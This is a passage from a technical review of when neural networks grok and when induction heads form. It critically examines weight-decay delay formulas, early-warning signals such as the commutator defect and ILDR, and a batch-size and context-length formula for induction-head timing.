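| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | none |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | none | none |

At weight decays (λ) between 0.1 and 1, every network grokked, and the delay was roughly proportional to 1/λ. But the formula's supposed constant fell steadily, from 625 at λ = 0.1 to 434 at λ = 1. Calibrating the formula at λ = 1 and using it at λ = 0.1 would therefore predict a delay about 30% too short, even with the right norms. The May runs showed the same drift, with the delay growing roughly as (1/λ)^1.26.

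The runs that failed to generalize at weak weight decay may have stopped too early. Extrapolating from the result at a weight decay of 0.1 gives a delay of about 121,000 steps at 0.01, and these runs stopped at 15,000. Truong and colleagues attribute the failures to the lack of a gap between the weight norm at memorization and the final norm, but any run that stopped before the weights had time to shrink would lack that gap. With no weight decay, the formula gives an infinite delay, which is wrong for at least Power and colleagues' division network, which eventually generalized.

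Strong weight decay causes a different failure. In the March networks, a weight decay of 2 kept the weights so small during training that V_mem was about 600, the same as V at the end, so the formula predicts no delay. But three networks took more than 40,000 steps on average and seven never grokked. In the May study, all three transformers with a weight decay of 2 grokked, at a median of 1,400 steps, and the formula's error was 15%. The weight decay at which the formula fails therefore depends on details that the formula leaves out. The March networks trained on half of the pairs in batches of 512, while the May networks trained on 40% of the pairs in a single batch.

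The same difference may explain a larger conflict in the learning-rate results. When Truong and colleagues cut the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001, the mean grokking time rose from 1,760 steps to about 100,000. This is almost six times the tenfold increase that the formula predicts if the norms stay the same. In the May study, the same cut raised the grokking time from about 3,000 steps to 35,600, close to the predicted tenfold increase.

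The optimizer also matters. The derivation starts from plain gradient descent, but in both studies plain gradient descent at the standard settings never memorized the training examples, because weight decay overwhelmed the gradient from the start. On a sparse parity task with 20 input bits, three of them relevant, training and test accuracy rose together within 100 steps. V was larger at the end than at memorization, so the lack of a delay agrees with the theory.

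### Changing the norm by hand

A formula can predict a delay without describing its cause. To test whether shrinking weights cause grokking, Truong and colleagues trained 12 networks, three under each of four conditions. The three unmodified networks all grokked within about 4,000 steps. The researchers rescaled the weights of three others after every step to keep V at the value it had at memorization, and switched off weight decay at memorization in another three. None of these six grokked within 30,000 steps.

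They also multiplied every weight by 0.9 once, at memorization, in the remaining three networks. This lowers V by 19%, which by the formula should bring grokking forward by about 420 steps. The median run grokked 80 steps later than the matching run with unscaled weights. The 95% confidence interval ran from 353 steps earlier to 419 steps later. This narrowly excludes the prediction, but three pairs of runs are weak evidence.

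Truong and colleagues explain this by the direction of the weights, meaning their sizes relative to one another. Multiplying every weight by 0.9 makes the weights smaller without changing their direction. In the networks that grokked, the direction had turned about 47 degrees since memorization by the time test accuracy reached 50%. In the six that never grokked, it turned only about 12 degrees. On this account, a network needs both smaller weights and a new direction. The formula contains only the norm, but it can work in ordinary training because the norm and the direction change together.

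### Can a threshold and an exponential law both be right?

In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (June 2026), Truong, Doan and colleagues held the weight norm at several values instead of one. Their main network had two layers and no attention, and it learned arithmetic modulo 59. They measured the norm itself, which is the square root of V.

When the researchers did not constrain the network's norm, it grokked at a norm of about 55. This apparent threshold, the critical norm, varied by only 1–2% as the share of pairs used for training went from 30% to 65%. But the network also grokked when they held its norm at a fixed multiple of the critical norm after memorization, whichever multiple they chose. The table gives the median of 16 seeds at a learning rate of 0.001.

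| Held norm ÷ critical norm | Median step of grokking |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

(The last figure is slightly too low, because a few networks had not grokked when training stopped at step 30,000.) If ρ is the held norm divided by the critical norm, a denser set of runs fitted

grokking time ∝ e^(7.6ρ)

for ρ between 0.85 and 1.25. Raising the held norm by a tenth of the critical value therefore roughly doubled the time. At 1.30 the growth had begun to slow, to about 70% of what the exponential predicts. Four clock sizes, from 41 to 71 hours, gave similar exponents, between 7.1 and 7.9.

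The May experiment, in which networks with a frozen norm never grokked, doesn't necessarily contradict this. It held the norm at about 2.2 times its threshold value. If the delay kept growing exponentially up to that point, grokking would take several thousand times as long, or tens of millions of steps. The growth probably slows before then, as it had begun to at 1.30, but a run of 30,000 steps is too short to distinguish a very long delay from a permanent failure. Truong and colleagues had earlier mistakenly concluded that a high norm prevented grokking, because no network held at 1.30 grokked within their budget of 20,000 steps.

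The results are harder to reconcile with the idea that crossing a weight-norm threshold causes grokking. When the researchers rescaled the weights once, to between 0.7 and 1.3 times the critical norm, and then let training continue normally, the network grokked within about 15% of its usual time. Even a network moved to 0.7, already below the threshold, didn't generalize at once, and its norm drifted back up. So crossing the threshold is not enough, and how long the network stays at a given norm matters.

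Truong and colleagues conclude that the critical norm is just the norm that weight decay has produced by the time the network generalizes. The logarithmic formula applies when the weights are free to shrink, and the exponential law applies when they are kept from shrinking.

A rough calculation, which they do not make, shows how the exponential law could produce an apparent threshold. Suppose that each training step completes a fraction 1/T of the progress toward generalization, where T is the grokking time at the network's current norm. Progress would then be about 2,000 times slower at twice the critical norm than at the critical norm. As the norm shrinks, nearly all of the progress would therefore happen near the end, within a narrow range of norms.

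We can test this explanation on the networks that trained freely. Tripling the weight decay makes the norm fall three times as fast, so the network should reach a lower norm by the time it generalizes, about 13% lower by this calculation. The measured critical norm fell 13%, from 63 to 55, when weight decay rose from 0.3 to 1, and another 11%, to 49, when it rose to 3. But a tenfold higher learning rate should also have lowered the critical norm by more than 10%, and it changed by less than 1%. The exponential law can therefore explain only part of the apparent threshold.

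For forecasting, the two laws differ most in how the learning rate affects the delay. When weights are free to shrink, the logarithmic formula predicts that an eightfold higher learning rate cuts the delay to an eighth. With the weight norm held at 1.15 times the critical value, the same increase cut the grokking time only from 13,426 steps to 8,007. A forecast that works in ordinary training could therefore fail in a run where something else controls the size of the weights.

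Layer normalization is one such complication. It rescales the numbers passing between layers to a standard size, so the size of the weights before it hardly affects the network's output. In a one-layer transformer with layer normalization, the total norm at grokking was no longer constant, and holding any one group of weights at a high norm at most doubled the time to grokking. Removing layer normalization restored the exponential law, with an exponent of about 15, twice as large as before. Part of the conflict remains open because the May paper describes its one-layer transformer as having layer normalization, so the exponential law may not be the reason its frozen networks never grokked.

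### A linear model with an exact delay

The total norm may be too crude to predict the delay. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) derives the delay for models simple enough to solve, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed features. Training uses squared error and momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one.

When a model has more weights than training examples, it can change some combinations of weights without changing its answer to any training example. Training gives no signal about these combinations, so only weight decay acts on them. Let q be the size of one such combination. With momentum, the step v becomes

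βv − ηλq.

Since q changes slowly, v settles near −ηλq/(1 − β), and q shrinks by the fraction ηλ/(1 − β) at each step. Shrinking from q₀ to a small value ε therefore takes about

((1 − β)/(ηλ)) · log(q₀/ε)

steps. With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 1 and β = 0.9, a hundredfold reduction takes about 460 steps. The exact solution gives about 410. Without momentum it would take about 4,600.

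The factor 1 − β appears only if weight decay is included in the momentum calculation. If the program shrinks the weights directly, as AdamW does, the factor disappears and the delay is ten times as long for β = 0.9. Two runs with the same learning rate, weight decay and momentum can therefore have very different delays if their software applies weight decay differently.

In the model, some combinations of weights affect no answers on training or test examples, so shrinking them does not affect generalization. The delay depends only on combinations that change the test answers but not the training answers. V sums both kinds, along with the weights that fit the training data, so two networks with the same V could be at very different distances from generalizing.

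Kim also trained networks on modular addition and found that the delay grew almost exactly in proportion to (1 − β)/(ηλ), with a fitted power of 1.01. That supports the dependence on the settings, but the linear model does not match how real networks respond to rescaling. In the linear model, shrinking the relevant combination once permanently shortens the delay, whereas the June networks recovered from a single rescaling and grokked at nearly the usual time. Unlike a linear model, a network keeps changing its features during training. Kim says the theory does not explain this feature learning, the abruptness of the rise in accuracy, or the effects of optimizers such as Adam.

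All of these experiments used small networks on arithmetic or parity tasks. The largest network in the May study had about 460,000 weights. Grokking on other data may not depend on shrinking weights. Truong and colleagues cite work by Golechha (2024), who found delayed generalization on handwritten digits and film reviews without weight decay, in networks whose weight norm was increasing. The formula gives no finite delay for such a run.

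## Which internal signals come before grokking, and can they date it?

Several quantities inside a network change hundreds or thousands of steps before it groks. None has reliably predicted when grokking will start on new tasks, and those tested on networks that never grok gave many false alarms. A good signal would still be useful because it could distinguish runs that differ only in their seed, which a delay formula can't do.

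### Two attempts from 2023

Nanda and colleagues tracked their clock-arithmetic network with two measures, one of which was restricted loss. For each pair of numbers, the network outputs 113 scores, one for each possible answer. They rewrote these scores as a sum of waves over the two inputs and found that the finished network used waves of only five frequencies. They then deleted all the other waves from the scores at earlier checkpoints and computed the loss from what remained. This restricted loss began to fall while the ordinary test loss was still flat.

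The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the waves of the five frequencies. Memorized answers are spread over many waves, so the deletion hardly affects a network that only memorizes, but it raises the loss of one that has begun to use the general method. The excluded loss rose between epochs 1,400 and 9,400.

A third measure is how unequally the weights are spread over all possible frequencies. Unlike these two losses, it doesn't require knowing the five frequencies, so anyone who suspected that the network would use waves could have computed it during the run. But it rose sharply only from about epoch 9,400, shortly before the test loss dropped.

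*Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses a signal that requires no knowledge of the solution. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on half the input pairs for arithmetic modulo 97, using a grid of learning rates and weight decays. For each setting, they took the training loss over the first 400 steps, filtered out its slow trend, and computed the variance of the remaining oscillations. A map of oscillation strength across the grid resembled a map of test accuracy at step 10,000. One of their networks generalized at about step 7,000, so a signal from the first 400 steps would come about 6,600 steps earlier.

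This method predicts whether a network will grok but not when. The grid included settings at which the network had not generalized by step 10,000, but the main comparison was visual. Without a threshold that separates the two groups, false alarms can't be counted. The resemblance could also come from the learning rate and weight decay, which affect both the oscillations and generalization and which the researcher knows before training starts. A stronger test would train networks from several seeds at the same settings and check whether the oscillations predict which ones grok.

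### Two batches in both orders

A newer signal measures how much the order of two training steps matters. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, calls it the commutator defect and computes it in four steps:

1. Save the current weights and draw two random batches, A and B.
2. Take a training step on A, then one on B.
3. Return to the saved weights and take the steps in the opposite order.
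4. Measure the distance between the two results and divide it by the lengths of the first step on A and the first step on B.

As a formula, this is

defect = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖),

where θ_AB is the list of weights after A then B, g_A is the gradient on batch A at the saved weights, and η is the step size.

Suppose a network has a single weight w, currently 3. Its loss is w² on batch A and 2(w − 1)² on batch B, so the slopes are 2w and 4(w − 1). With a step size of 0.1, a step on A moves the weight to 2.4, and a step on B then moves it to 1.84. In the opposite order, the weight moves to 2.2 and then to 1.76. The defect is the difference between the two results, 0.08, divided by the product of the first steps' lengths, 0.6 × 0.8, which gives about 0.17. If each slope were constant, the order would make no difference, so the defect reflects the curvature of the loss, which is how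 fast the slopes change as the weights move.

The defect also depends on how steep the slopes are. If the weight starts at 1.5, the curvature is the same and the results again differ by 0.08, but the first steps are 0.3 and 0.2 long. The defect is 1.33, eight times as large. Slopes shrink when any network fits its training examples, whether or not it is about to generalize. Memorization could therefore cause part of a rise in the defect, and Xu does not separate the two effects.

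The alarm goes off when the defect exceeds both 20 and 10 times its early value, which is the median of the first three measurements. In the first study, a two-layer transformer was trained on six arithmetic operations modulo 97. It grokked four of them with all three seeds, and in these 12 runs the alarm went off 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%.

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, applied the same rule to two other tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, it reads a string of parentheses and gives the number still open at each position. A run counted as having grokked when its test accuracy was at least 98% at three checks in a row. The alarm preceded grokking in all 15 Dyck runs that grokked, by 200 to 65,000 steps, and in all 11 SCAN runs that both grokked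 and gave an alarm, by 800 to 112,000 steps. A twelfth SCAN run grokked at step 2,500 with no alarm.

The lead times depend heavily on the definition of grokking. For six of the runs, Xu also gives the step at which accuracy first reached 95%.

| Task and seed | Alarm | First reached 95% | Held 98% for three checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck, 42 | 200 | 600 | 2,900 |
| Dyck, 137 | 200 | 1,400 | 4,400 |
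| Dyck, 2024 | 200 | 1,000 | 7,500 |
| SCAN, 42 | 700 | 3,000 | 6,500 |
| SCAN, 137 | 1,700 | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| SCAN, 2024 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 7,200 |

With the lower threshold, the average lead falls from about 4,700 steps to 800 on Dyck, and from about 5,800 to 2,000 on SCAN. Most of the reported warning therefore came after the network had first reached 95%. In a Dyck run at a learning rate of 0.01, the alarm went off at step 900, the same step at which accuracy first passed 98%. Accuracy then crossed 98% more than 80 times during training and did not stay above it until step 11,900, so the run counts as a lead time of 11,000 steps.

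### Turning the alarm into a date

A forecaster who hears the alarm needs to know how much longer the network will take. For the 11 SCAN runs, Xu fitted

lead = 0.149 · t^1.18,

where t is the step at which the network groks. The fit accounts for 99% of the variation, and Xu suggests using laws of this kind to predict when generalization will follow an alarm. But t is exactly what the forecaster doesn't know. The forecaster knows only the alarm step a, which is t minus the lead:

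a = t − 0.149 · t^1.18.

As the grokking time t increases, the alarm step a rises and then falls, because the lead grows faster than t. The alarm step peaks at about 2,400, when t^0.18 = 1/(0.149 × 1.18), or t ≈ 15,600. An alarm before that peak step fits two grokking times, and a later alarm fits none. Beyond t ≈ 39,000, the lead is longer than t, so the alarm would have to sound before training began.

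The actual runs show how badly this works as a forecast.

| Alarm step | Grokking steps that fit the law | Actual grokking steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,600 or 33,000 | 1,800, 7,200 and 14,500 |
| 1,500 | 4,700 or 29,000 | 4,000 and 16,000 |
| 2,000 | 8,000 or 24,000 | 14,000 and 27,000 |
| 3,000 | none | 115,000 |

Different learning rates don't explain all of this spread. The two runs with an alarm at step 1,500 had the same learning rate, and so did the two with an alarm at step 2,000.

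The law fits well but is of little use. The alarms all came between steps 700 and 3,000, while the grokking times ranged from 1,700 to 115,000, so in most runs the lead nearly equals the grokking time, t. Plotting one against the other therefore gives a tight curve whatever the alarm does. If the alarm had come at exactly step 1,000 in all 11 runs, it would have contained no information about the run, yet the fitted exponent would have been 1.21 and the law would still have accounted for 98.5% of the variation.

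Runs in which the real alarm came later tended to grok later, with a rank correlation of 0.69. But the learning rate alone, which is set before training starts, gives a higher correlation of 0.78.

The Dyck law has the same flaw. Its exponent is 1.13. No alarm should come later than about step 2,300, but two runs had alarms at steps 9,000 and 13,500. At a learning rate of 0.001, all three seeds had an alarm at step 200, about as early as the rule allows, since it needs three measurements for its baseline. The three networks held 98% accuracy from steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500, so the alarm could not distinguish them.

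To show that the defect can predict when grokking will happen, someone would have to fit t directly to the alarm step and the learning rate, then test the fit on held-out runs. Xu reports no such test.

### Alarms that no grokking follows

Networks trained on two of the six arithmetic operations never grokked, but their defect still grew to 30–50 times its early value, well past the tenfold threshold. In the runs that grokked, it grew at least 513-fold. A threshold of 100 would separate the two groups in hindsight, but their curves overlap early in training, so the higher threshold would delay the alarm. The defect grew comparably when Xu trained networks on the other four operations without weight decay, and those networks did not generalize either. Xu concludes that the defect can be used to detect that something is changing but not to predict whether a network will grok.

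The alarm also misses transitions. Xu trained networks on the six operations at six learning rates, with three seeds each. The same four operations grokked at every rate. If they did so with every seed, 72 runs grokked, but only 43 had a detectable alarm. Many of the misses were probably at high learning rates, where the defect peaked at only about 20 to 60.

On SCAN and Dyck, Xu reports no false positives among six networks trained without weight decay. This means only that none of the six grokked. To count false alarms, we would need to know how many of them had a defect that passed the threshold, which Xu does not report. One SCAN run and one Dyck run with weight decay also failed to grok, and the tables of alarm times omit them.

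Another signal seems to do better. In the arithmetic study, Xu looked at the ten most recent changes to the weights and measured the gap in strength between their second and third most important directions. This gap shrank about 40-fold on average in the 12 runs that grokked. It shrank in only one of the 12 runs without weight decay, and that network also grokked, at step 41,700. But Xu measured the shrinkage from the gap's highest value before grokking to its value at grokking, so a forecaster could not have computed it in advance. The comparison is also an easy test, because a forecaster already knows which runs have no weight decay.

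*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* gives the clearest count of false alarms. Its detector tracks the probabilities a network gives to the right answers on 100 training examples. In each short window of training, it fits a linear rule for how these probabilities change from step to step, and it raises an alarm when the rule's error rises far above the run's baseline.

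| Alarm rule | Transitions caught | False alarms | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error above 5 times baseline | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| Error above 10 times baseline, two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| Error above 20 times baseline | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not given |

Under the middle rule, which the researchers chose, four of the ten alarms came before a transition. Five of the 17 networks grokked, so an alarm raised the chance of grokking only from 29% to 40%. Some of the false alarms may have been early warnings, because training stopped at step 6,000 and a slow network could have grokked later. The lead time is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 142 to 2,426 steps. On another set of seeds, the same rule produced almost no alarms, even for networks that grokked.

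### Raising and lowering the defect

If a large defect helps to cause grokking, raising it should make grokking come sooner. In modular arithmetic, Xu repeatedly pushed the weights in the direction in which the two batch orders give different results. All 27 networks grokked at about the usual time.

On Dyck, a single push of this kind brought grokking forward from about step 2,900 to step 1,500. On SCAN, a single push stopped the network from grokking within its training budget, but repeated small amounts of noise led to grokking at about step 8,500, which Xu counts as a 32% speed-up. The evidence for this speed-up is weak because two sets of unmodified runs differ by more than the supposed effect. At the same learning rate, unmodified SCAN networks grokked between steps 9,500 and 17,500 in this experiment but between steps 6,500 and 7,200 in the main one.

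Xu also restricted training to the few directions along which the weights had moved most in an earlier run. This delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks. In modular arithmetic, a full restriction to 16 such directions stopped all 12 networks from grokking, but so did a full restriction to 16 random directions. The choice of directions mattered when the restriction was partial. Removing 75% of the movement in other directions delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, while partial restrictions to random directions changed the time by less than 50 steps. Grokking therefore seems to need movement outside the directions that dominate the run. This doesn't help to date grokking, because the experiments changed how the network trained as well as the size of the defect.

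### Clusters of examples with the same answer

In April 2026, Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, proposed a signal that looks at how a network represents its inputs. Just before it computes an answer, the network has turned each input into a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. Golwala groups held-out examples by their correct answer, finds the centre of each group, and computes

ILDR = (mean squared distance between centres) / (mean squared distance of examples from their own centre).

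While the network only memorizes, held-out examples with the same answer are scattered. As it learns a general method, they move closer together and the ratio rises. The flag triggers when the ratio exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000, a threshold Golwala chose using one seed and then kept fixed.

In each of eight networks that learned multiplication modulo 97, the flag came 500 to 1,300 steps before held-out accuracy passed 95%, and 950 steps before on average. The weight norm fell too late to serve as a warning, an average of 450 steps after grokking. A third signal, based on slow changes in the gradient, came 2,300 steps before grokking with one seed and 6,500 steps after it with another.

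We can use these eight runs to test whether the flag dates grokking. If we predict when each network groks by adding the average lead time of the other seven to the step of its flag, the mean error is about 240 steps. Guessing the average grokking step of the other seven, without the flag, gives an error of 400, so the flag helps here. But Golwala also reports five further runs, apparently with the same settings, in which the lead ranged from 200 to 2,000 steps. In those runs, adding 950 steps to the flag gives a mean error of 490 steps, only slightly better than the 520 from guessing the average grokking step of the first eight.

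A fixed lead time does not work for other tasks. The flag came 2,900 steps before grokking for division, but 14,800 steps before it for combining permutations of five objects (step 5,400, with grokking at step 20,200). Golwala states that the flag does not predict how long full generalization will take.

The flag may also give less warning than the lead times suggest. In the five further runs, held-out accuracy 200 steps after the flag was between 32% and 37% in three networks, 99% in another and 7% in the last. Guessing would give about 1%, so accuracy was already rising at around the time of the flag. Golwala does not test the obvious baseline of an alarm set at, say, 5% held-out accuracy.

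Using step 3,000 for the baseline is another weakness, because it works only if the network groks later. When Golwala trained on 40% of the pairs instead of 30%, the network grokked at step 3,000 and the flag came 500 steps later. With 50%, both came at step 3,100.

Golwala did not test the flag on networks that fail to grok on their own, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. The closest evidence comes from an experiment that changed the settings as soon as the flag appeared. After the learning rate was cut to a tenth, two of three networks had not grokked by step 20,000. Cutting the weight decay to a tenth delayed grokking from an average of about step 5,600 to step 16,300. Even a perfect flag could therefore date grokking only if the settings stayed the same afterwards.

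### What the July 2026 audit invalidates

Researchers often describe the solution a network has learned by measuring its internal structure at the moment it groks. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) tested whether these measurements are reliable, mainly using the effective rank of the embedding. The embedding is the table that turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, and its effective rank is roughly the number of directions those lists span.

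In small networks without attention that learned arithmetic modulo 59, the effective rank kept falling for at least 10,000 steps after grokking. In the networks that grokked addition fastest, it fell from about 50 at grokking to about 7 at the end of training. The rank at grokking was typically three to five times the final rank, or 1.3 to 1.5 times in transformers trained to convergence. Measuring the rank at grokking could also miss differences between networks. Two groups had ranks of 46 and 48 at grokking, but 42 and 12 after long training.

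The audit therefore invalidates conclusions about a finished network that are based on measurements taken at the grokking step. It doesn't rule out using the commutator defect or ILDR as warning signals, because a warning only has to come before the transition and need not describe the final solution. Truong treats such detectors as complementary to the audit.

Effective rank looks like a poor warning signal for grokking. A forecaster who waited for the embedding to reach its final low rank would be thousands of steps too late. The forecaster could instead set a threshold partway through the fall in rank, but the right threshold depends on the architecture. In a transformer without layer normalization, 87% of the fall came before grokking. Adding layer normalization and changing nothing else reduced this to 25%, so a threshold at half of the total fall would be reached before grokking in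 the first network and after it in the second. These percentages come from only a few seeds.

Truong also reports that a small sample gave a misleading result in the audit itself. When the audit covered four or five settings of the weight norm, the norm appeared to determine when the embedding finished compressing, with a correlation of 0.95 on modular addition. With nine settings, the correlation was 0.29. Most of the evidence for grokking detectors comes from similarly small samples.

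## What determines when induction heads form?

The formation of induction heads is a well-studied transition in ordinary language models, and it happens early in training. When the learning rate and the text are fixed, the timing depends mainly on the batch size and the context size, which is the number of tokens in each training passage. A formula with only these two inputs has an average error of about 20%, measured on settings used to fit it. It seems to predict formation too early when contexts are long.

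### How an induction head works

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If a passage contains "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" appears again later, the head makes "Dursley" more likely as the next word. The head does this for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never appeared together in training.

The mechanism needs two attention layers. Suppose the text so far is "Mrs Dursley was thin. Mrs", with each word as one token.

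1. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "Dursley" now also records that "Mrs" came before.
2. In the second layer, the induction head compares the current token, the second "Mrs", with these records. The match is at "Dursley", so most of the attention goes there.
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" to the output, which raises its probability.

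A single ordinary layer is not enough, because before step 1 nothing at the position of "Dursley" shows that "Mrs" came before it.

The usual test for an induction head is the prefix-matching score. Researchers give the model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row, such as "k 7 q m k 7 q m". At each token in the second copy, they measure how much attention a head gives to the token that followed the same token in the first copy. At the second "7", for example, only attention to the first "q" counts. The score is the average over the second copy, so a perfect induction head scores 1. The tokens are random so that knowledge of ordinary phrases can't help.

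Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked this score during the training of 34 transformers. In models with 13 million to 13 billion weights, induction heads formed abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. In the same window, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4. In a separate set of small models, the same change occurred at 1 to 3 billion tokens, though ordinary one-layer models never showed it. The token counts for the larger models are approximate because each checkpoint was saved at twice the step count of the previous one.

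The date also depends on which heads researchers examine. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) checked every head at every checkpoint in three models with about a billion active weights. In one of them, OLMoE, the two strongest induction heads at formation gave the right token 165 and 156 times the attention it would have received if attention were spread evenly. By the end of training, these figures had fallen to 3 and 1. Researchers who traced back only the induction heads in the finished model would have missed both.

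### A formula with two inputs

In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) asked whether training settings alone could predict when induction heads form. They trained models with 50, 125 and 350 million weights from scratch on a billion tokens of English web text. For the smallest model, they varied the batch size from 4 to 512 passages with the context size fixed at 1,024 tokens, and the context size from 4 to 2,048 tokens with the batch size fixed at 16 passages. Contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never produced a head that scored above chance.

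To date formation, they fitted three straight lines to the highest prefix-matching score over time: a flat stretch, a rise and a levelling-off. The formation step is where the rise begins. They added six public Pythia models with up to 7 billion weights, which brought the total to 35, and fitted

steps = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62),

where B is the batch size and C is the context size. The constant e^13.26 is about 574,000. For a batch of 16 and a context of 1,024, the formula gives 574,000/(2.79 × 73.5), or about 2,800 steps. Each step processes 16 × 1,024 tokens, so the model has seen about 46 million tokens by then. With a batch of 512, the heads form after only about 780 steps, but the model has seen about 410 million tokens.

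With larger batches, induction heads therefore form after fewer steps but more tokens. Each step uses the gradient averaged over its batch. A larger batch makes that average less noisy, so each step makes more progress, but progress per step grows by less than the number of tokens per step. The exponent of B would be 1 if only the total number of tokens mattered, and 0 if only the number of steps mattered. At 0.37, a batch 32 times larger needs about 1/3.6 of the steps and nine times as many tokens. A forecaster who assumed that the heads always form after the same number of tokens would then be wrong by a factor of nine.

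Model size made no significant difference to when induction heads formed. The fitted exponent for the number of weights was −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.130 to 0.125. That interval is consistent with a 140-fold increase in size almost halving the formation time or nearly doubling it, but there is no sign of a strong effect. Forecasters could therefore use a small model with the same batch size and context length to predict when induction heads will form in a large one.

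### How well did the formula do?

Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed formation times. They fitted the formula using all 35 models in this comparison, so none was held out. Comparing tokens rather than steps also inflates the correlation. Both token counts are a number of steps multiplied by B × C, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million, so they would rise together even if the predicted steps were inaccurate.

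Their cross-validation is a fairer test. They fitted the formula to 28 models, used it to predict when induction heads would form in the other seven, and repeated this until every model had been held out. The predictions explained 77% to 93% of the variation in the held-out groups. But this test is still easy, because all six Pythia models have the same batch and context size. When one was held out, the formula had almost certainly been fitted to another with identical inputs.

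Aoyama and colleagues also repeated six settings with two extra seeds each. The table compares the average formation step with the formula.

| Batch | Context | Measured step | Formula | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 15,600 | −23% |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 6,600 | −2% |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 2,800 | −13% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 1,800 | −37% |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 1,300 | +34% |
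| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 780 | −5% |

The average error is about 19%, even though the fit included one seed from each setting. Results varied less between seeds, with standard deviations of about 2% to 16%, so most of the larger errors come from the formula's shape.

The measured times level off as context length and batch size grow, while the formula predicts that they keep falling. Doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens cut the measured time by 11%, whereas the formula predicts 35%. Increasing the batch size from 16 to 128 cut it by a factor of 3.3, but going from 128 to 512 cut it by a factor of only 1.2. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that once a batch is large enough to give an accurate gradient, extra examples add little. The times for the larger batches are less certain because the checkpoints were 100 million tokens apart after the first 100 million, and the heads in the batch-128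 runs formed at about 127 million tokens.

The small models of Olsson and colleagues provide a rough outside check on the formula. They had a context of 8,192 tokens and processed about a million tokens per step, which implies a batch of about 128. The formula predicts that induction heads form after about 360 steps, or 370 million tokens. They formed at 1 to 3 billion tokens, so the prediction is too early by a factor of at least 2.7. The test is imperfect because the context was four times longer than any used to fit the formula, the learning rate was still rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens, and the two papers date the change differently. But a forecaster would face similar differences with a new model.

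Aoyama and colleagues trained every model on text from the same source, with a peak learning rate of 0.0005 and a weight decay of 0.1, and they did not compare optimizers. The fixed learning rate is an especially important limitation. The grokking delay depends strongly on the learning rate, so the constant in this formula may well depend on it too.

A second version of the formula predicts when a head starts to form, which is earlier than when the model can copy reliably. Aoyama and colleagues fitted it to the step at which accuracy on the repeated random sequence begins to rise. For a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024, it gives about 9,200 steps instead of 2,800.

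### What the text must contain

Whether induction heads form at all depends on how often copying from earlier in the text correctly predicts the next token. Aoyama and colleagues describe this with two numbers. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the passage, and reliability is how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. The second A is again followed by B, and the second E is again followed by F. The second B is followed by E instead of C, and nothing follows the second F, so the reliability is 0.5.

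They trained 60 small models on artificial text that imitated the word pairs of real English, each with a different combination of frequency and reliability. A sharp boundary separated the models that formed induction heads from those that did not:

reliability = 0.156 / frequency^0.378.

If 10% of tokens are repeats, about 37% of those repeats must be followed by the same token as before for induction heads to form. If only 1% of tokens are repeats, the figure rises to 89%. How reliably the same token follows matters more than how often tokens repeat. When it followed only 10% of the time, no model formed induction heads, however often tokens repeated.

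This boundary does not hold for real text. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, at a context of 64 tokens, about 17% of tokens are repeats and only 7% of these have the same successor. The boundary would require about 30%, yet induction heads did form at that context size. One possible reason is that some passages of real text are much more repetitive than others, while the artificial text had the same rates throughout the second half of every sequence. The more repetitive passages could therefore be enough to produce induction heads even when the average over the whole dataset falls below the boundary.

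The amount of repetition has a less certain effect on timing. In another experiment, Aoyama and colleagues kept the batch and context fixed and changed the share of real passages that contained a repeated pair. With more repetition, the prefix-matching score rose faster and further. Induction heads also tended to form earlier, but this trend was not significant, and there were too few runs to rule out a real effect.

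Repetition alone was not enough either. In fully artificial text where each token was drawn independently of the one before it, apart from the imposed repeats, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9. Other measures showed copying in some of these models. Near the boundary, induction heads formed only when the text had a few very common tokens, many rare ones, and groups of tokens that behaved alike.

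No particular piece of text seems to make induction heads form. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimated which training examples contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly over training, even though the induction score jumped. The heads continued to develop even when the researchers masked 95% of the examples from the period of the jump. A forecaster would therefore gain little by looking for unusual data just before the jump.

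### Why longer contexts can also delay formation

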